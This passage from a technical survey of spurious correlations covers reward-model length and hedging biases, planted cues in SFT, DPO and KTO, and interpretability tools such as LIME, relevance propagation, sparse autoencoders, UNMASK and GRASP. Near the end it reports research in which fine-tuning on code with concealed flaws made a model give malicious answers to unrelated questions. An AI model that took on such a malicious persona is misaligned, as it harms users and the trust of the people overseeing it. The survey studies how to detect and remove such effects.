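| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

With the penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the correction a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Dropping hedges shortens an answer and can raise its score, because reward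 models tend to score the absence of hedges as confidence.

The researchers also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can establish whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what the language model writes after training, and the fixed set does not contain those answers. Imitation learning has a similar problem when the imitator meets situations its expert never visited. The researchers found that none of 30 published papers on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to establish success. They recommend using the corrected reward model for training or selection, starting from at least two language models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

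They also tested an existing correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all questions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four newest reward models then tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original one. The second comparison matters more because a language model chooses among answers to one question at a time.

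Fein and colleagues remove information about length from the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. They then delete the part of each new activation that lies along this direction. In a test that chose the best of 64 answers, the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced the penalty on expressions of doubt, but it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

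### When to keep a correlate

A reward model that ignored length could lose useful information, because some questions need long answers and a longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one missed. Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious, but a developer can still check whether people prefer the longer answer when the extra words add nothing.

Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed and require only that padding a correct answer not make it lose to a wrong one. The reward model may still respond to length in other cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human preferences as the standard. If people choose the version with lists 85% of the time, the reward model should too, and pushing it towards 50% would be a mistake. In their result for list formatting, the correlate reflected a real preference and the correction did harm.

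An average preference can be wrong for many individuals. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset mostly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting this one feature separately for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly but reliably improved predictions of that person's other choices. A developer could personalise formatting this way without tailoring an assistant's politics to each user.

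Features also correlate with each other, so removing one can affect another that the developer wants to keep. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement in such conversations, although the one in their training experiment did not significantly change sycophancy.

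### Planted cues and three ways of fine-tuning

The training method might also affect how much a language model relies on a cue. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on data with planted patterns.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning of the good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs but needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry penalty to a score computed from the language model itself,

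r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and its penalty borrows from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

The researchers used three sizes of Llama model, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and planted each pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, the good answers contained a date and the bad ones did not. Other patterns narrowed the range of answers, so that every correct answer to a mathematics problem was between 1 and 5, or every good answer to a question about a document was "no answer". The table gives the three models' average accuracy with each pattern in 10% and 90% of examples.

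| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents: certain words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Documents: a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents: answer late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
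| Documents: "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

DPO and KTO were more accurate in mathematics, and SFT was more accurate on most of the document tasks. On two further instruction tasks, all three methods did too badly for a useful comparison. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of pattern.

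However, the most accurate method was not always the most resistant to the pattern. SFT had the highest accuracy on documents at 10% but also the largest drops, including a 36-point drop when it learned to reply "no answer". DPO lost no more than about 3 points on any task in the table. In mathematics, SFT was the least accurate method, but its accuracy did not fall as the pattern became more common.

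The training settings may explain part of this. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO made one pass with rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005. The models trained with DPO and KTO therefore probably changed less from the original Llama models, so they would have kept more of their skill at arithmetic and relied less on the planted patterns. Without results for the original models or for data with no planted pattern, the experiment cannot separate the effect of these settings from a real advantage of learning from preferences.

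A model that had learned to put a date in every answer could still answer correctly, so stable accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignored the pattern. To find out whether the model had learned it, the researchers would have had to count how often unnecessary dates appeared in the answers.

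## Tests of methods that look inside trained models

Shuieh and colleagues could have checked for unnecessary dates because they had planted them. A developer who doesn't know what to look for might inspect the trained model to find the cue. Several tools exist for this, but researchers have mostly tested them on cues they already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the tools find cues that nobody suspected.

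### In the data, in the model, in use

Reports of spurious cues often run together three different findings:

- The cue is in the data. Knowing the cue changes the probability of the label, which an audit such as G-AUDIT can establish without examining the finished model.
- The model encodes the cue. Someone can recover the cue from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. The usual test trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the activations.
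- The model relies on the cue. Changing the cue and nothing else changes the model's answer.

Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds shows that a probe's accuracy in detecting a feature doesn't establish how much the network relies on it. Retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a probe on them would detect the background equally well before and after, but the retrained network relies on the background much less.

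### Heat maps and local explanations

A local explanation describes why a model gave one particular answer. For pictures, it is usually a heat map that colours each region by how much it contributed to the answer.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the model's output f for each altered copy z. It then fits a simple linear model g, which predicts that output from the patches still visible, by minimising

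Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The patches with the largest weights in g form the explanation. Hiding patches is an intervention, so LIME does test what the model relies on, but only near one picture and only for cues that sit in a patch. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone isn't in any particular patch.

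For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanations showed that it used words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody had planted this cue. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. Crowdworkers with no training in machine learning could improve the classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant in the explanations.

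#### The wolf-and-husky study

The same paper contains the wolf detector that a later article described as an accident. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it bad by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The resulting classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, including a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the same questions again.

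| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, and the two mistakes already pointed to it, which may be why 12 students mentioned it before seeing any explanations. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

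### Sorting heat maps into groups

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found cues that nobody had planted. Their heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score. A unit j with relevance R_j passes it to the units i that fed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

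R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

Researchers compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the older model's heat maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright mark. When the researchers erased the mark from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. The heat maps had suggested that the model relied on the mark, and these two edits established that it did.

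A person can't study thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also designed a procedure called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Look for large gaps in the eigenvalues that the algorithm computes, which indicate well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups that stand out.

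The procedure produced four groups for horses. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on the copyright mark in the last two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Individual heat maps had already revealed the model's reliance on the mark.

The better evidence for clustering comes from pictures of aeroplanes. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the developers had padded the borders by repeating the edge pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers missed this when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after the clustering. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Inspecting a model this way can therefore reveal an unsuspected cue, at least when the cue appears in a consistent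 place in many pictures and somebody recognises what the highlighted area contains.

### Explanations tested with planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. In X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

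The researchers first confirmed that the models used the cues. They added each cue to pictures that a model had not assigned to the class linked to that cue, and counted how often the model's answer switched to that class. They classed a model as reliant on a cue if more than 85% of its answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. They therefore knew which models relied on a cue before they looked at any explanation.

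For heat maps, they measured the visual similarity between two maps on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant model, tagged picture, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
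| Normal model, tagged picture, against a map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reliant against normal model, pictures without the tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it (first row), but they also highlight it fairly often when the model ignores it, so a bright tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. An engineer who saw only such a map might reject a sound model.

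The last row represents an engineer whose test pictures happen not to contain the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. The three lower scores don't quite fit that conclusion, because on the researchers' scale they mean that the two models' maps differed considerably. The conclusion is probably still right, because an engineer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a map of an untagged picture can't point to a tag.

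All the heat-map methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A heat map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. The methods had the same problem with sepia.

The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a model's answers depend on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did not detect the blur. Influence functions rank training pictures by how much they affected an answer. They also helped only when someone picked a test picture that contained the cue.

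#### What 200 people made of the explanations

In another study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
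|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The model that relied on the spurious correlation got a median rating below the midpoint only from people who had both a warning and TCAV. Without a warning, explanations made people less confident in that model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal model a 3.

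These results are compatible with the earlier successes. In the wolf study, the cue was visible in the pictures people examined, and two of those pictures did not fit the pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined whole classes of pictures and then tested their suspicions by editing pictures. Adebayo and colleagues removed some of these advantages. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on that task.

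### Removing a gender cue from inside a language model

A heat map refers to places in the input, but the features that a model computes from the input may be closer to concepts such as "blurred" or "female". Single units in a network are a poor guide to these features, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, tries to separate them. Here it rebuilds an activation vector x from its dictionary of features,

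x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j + b,

where d_j is the direction that stands for feature j, z_j is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total activity, so most of the z_j are zero for any given input.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features on a cue that the training data could not show to be spurious. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly, like the cue s = x in the linear example.

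Their method, SHIFT, first estimates how much each feature a contributes to the classifier's error m on an input x, by setting the feature to zero:

effect = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x).

This picked out 67 features. The researchers then looked at texts that activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to a person's profession. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

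The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
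| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT came close to training on balanced data without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. People supplied the missing information by judging the features. Marks and colleagues also tried selecting features using labels from the balanced data. Switching off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, lower than with human judgment. Doing the same with 55 individual units gave 41.5%, and the researchers could interpret hardly any of those units.

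In principle, SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance, but the cue was easy to guess here because anyone comparing male professors with female nurses would think of gender. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models with a method called CircuitLasso, which matched or slightly beat SHIFT while using fewer features and less computing time.

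### Whether the features are real, and whether they last

Later tests cast doubt on the dictionaries themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many an autoencoder found. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and most were rare, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, because they had learned the most common features. A cue that appears in few training examples could easily be among the features they miss.

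Researchers trained autoencoders on a real language model while keeping important parts of the autoencoders frozen at random values. These did about as well as fully trained autoencoders on the standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that feature.

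The features may also stop working on new kinds of data, which is where a developer most needs them. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that a feature found in data where gender and profession are correlated may have a different function in data where they aren't. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the general point that training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its features behave on other data.

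That paper also shows that a network can encode a cue that the autoencoder's dictionary represents poorly or not at all, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the cue. On a small image dataset, a simple classifier could identify the category from the network's raw activations almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998. The best combinations of autoencoder features reached 0.897 with one autoencoder design and 0.752 with another.

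This problem may be partly fixable. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) confirms that probes built on autoencoder features do worse on shifted data than probes on raw activations, but narrows the gap by masking part of the input during training. Returning to raw activations is not a complete solution, since *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both kinds of probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, a male nurse is a new combination for a model trained only on male professors and female nurses.

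The search for a feature can itself be misled by a spurious cue. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that were more active in text containing reasoning. Most of these features also responded when the researchers inserted a few associated words into other text. The paper recommends treating such correlations as hypotheses and testing them by intervention.

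Some of this criticism does not apply to SHIFT, because its researchers intervened on the features and tested the result on data without the link to gender. But a developer with only the biased biographies could not have run that test.

### Proposing cues and then checking them by intervention

*UNMASK* avoids internal features and works with patterns that a person can read. Its main test case is MultiNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses. The procedure goes as follows:

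1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word".
2. The system runs the programs, repairs faulty ones and merges near-duplicates. On MultiNLI this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. It tests whether each pattern predicts a label in one part of the data, repeats the test on another part, and keeps the ten best patterns.
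4. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier doesn't choose that label unusually often there, the pattern drops out.
5. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. The program from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
6. The system measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

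Steps 1 to 3 find cues in the data, and steps 4 to 6 check whether a classifier relies on them. The researchers tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. In the table, an odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Classifiers that rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
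| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or similar in premise, "never" or similar in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. An audit of the dataset could not have revealed this difference. The strength of a pattern's link in the data also predicted its effect poorly, since the largest change came from a pattern with a modest odds ratio.

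The paper cites the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model, but the figures don't prove this. The average change of −7.4 points is well past the 3-point threshold, so the pattern presumably failed because the result was not significant. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may have left too few examples to test. It would be more accurate to say that the model was not shown to rely on the pattern than to say that it does not rely on it.

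Film reviews served as a control. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" strongly predicted sentiment, so steps 1 to 3 flagged them. But when the editing model removed these words and kept the sentiment, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average, and the system reported no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could test. This is the right result if one agrees with Eisenstein that "amazing" is a legitimate reason to call a review positive.

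On a dataset of toxic online comments, the system found ten patterns, and both classifiers relied on all of them. Six contained terms for religious, racial or sexual identities. The researchers then used the patterns as group labels for last-layer retraining, which raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with labels supplied by people. However, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults like "idiot", which is hard to call spurious in a test for toxicity, so someone still has to decide which of the verified patterns a classifier should ignore.

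The system can find only cues that can be written as short programs, so it misses cues such as a writer's general style. Its edits can also change more than the target pattern. When several patterns occurred together, it usually removed them all, so the measured change may overstate the effect of each. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### Reading a cue from the change in weights

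Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the spurious cue in how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to each weight matrix it adjusts. This change can be written as a sum of parts σuvᵀ, where v is a direction in the layer's input, u is the output direction it is mapped to, and σ is the strength of the part. Their method, GRASP, treats the part with the largest σ as the cue.

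Their main example comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The instructions for generating the code had asked for concealed flaws, like those a malicious programmer might write. In the terms used here, the curator's intention is a confounder that produced both the task (writing flawed code) and the cue (a malicious persona). When the training data gave an educational reason for the same code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

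The theory treats the weight update from each training example as the sum of a cue part and a task part. It then makes three assumptions:

- The cue is coherent. Its part of the update has the same directions u_S and v_S in every example, and only the strength varies, with an average of α.
- The task is complex. Its average update μ is spread about evenly over r different directions, as it might be if flawed code involved many kinds of flaw.
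- The cue is surprising. Its pull on the weights is much stronger than the task's, because the original model had no reason to expect the two together. It must also be much stronger than the random variation between examples, τ, after averaging over N examples.

Under these assumptions, the strongest directions u₁ and v₁ in ΔW satisfy

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (α√r) − O(τ / (α√N)).

A value of 1 on the left means the method has found the cue's directions exactly. Without the last term, the right side is 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96 if the cue is ten times as strong as the task and the task covers 25 directions. It is 1 − 2/2 = 0 if the cue and the task are equally strong and the task covers only four directions. The left side is never negative, so the bound then guarantees nothing. More data would not help, because it shrinks only the last term.

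Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this a strength because the method should not identify a factor that isn't dominant. But every ΔW has a strongest part, so the algorithm returns an answer whether or not the assumptions hold. A developer can't check the bound directly, since that would require measuring the cue and the task separately. If the strongest part were the task itself, removing it would damage the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The researchers advise inspecting the directions and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them.

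Removal takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find u₁ and v₁ for each adjusted matrix, then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, subtracting from every update g its component along those directions: g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ.

This leaves alone whatever the original model already knew about the persona, and only stops the fine-tuning from strengthening it.

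| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary → GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | 59.1% → 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% → 0.6% misaligned answers | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice from Reddit | 47.3% → 39.7% right-leaning answers | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

The first figure includes incoherent answers. Without them, the ordinary model was misaligned 4.0% of the time and the corrected one still 0.0%. On this task, GRASP also did better than a version that found the direction from labelled examples of good and bad answers. With that version, misalignment returned with longer training.

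The Reddit experiment is the closest to ordinary human data, because people wrote the posts. The researchers deliberately chose posts so that 70% leaned right, and after fine-tuning, the model's answers on unrelated political topics also shifted right. Before fine-tuning, 33.6% of those answers leaned right. GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. With or without GRASP, the fine-tuned model's financial advice was less substantial than the original model's, which scored 1.69.

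Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose all three datasets because the assumptions plausibly held there, and they knew which side effect to measure in each. A developer who didn't know the cue would get a pair of directions for every adjusted matrix and would still have to work out what they represent.
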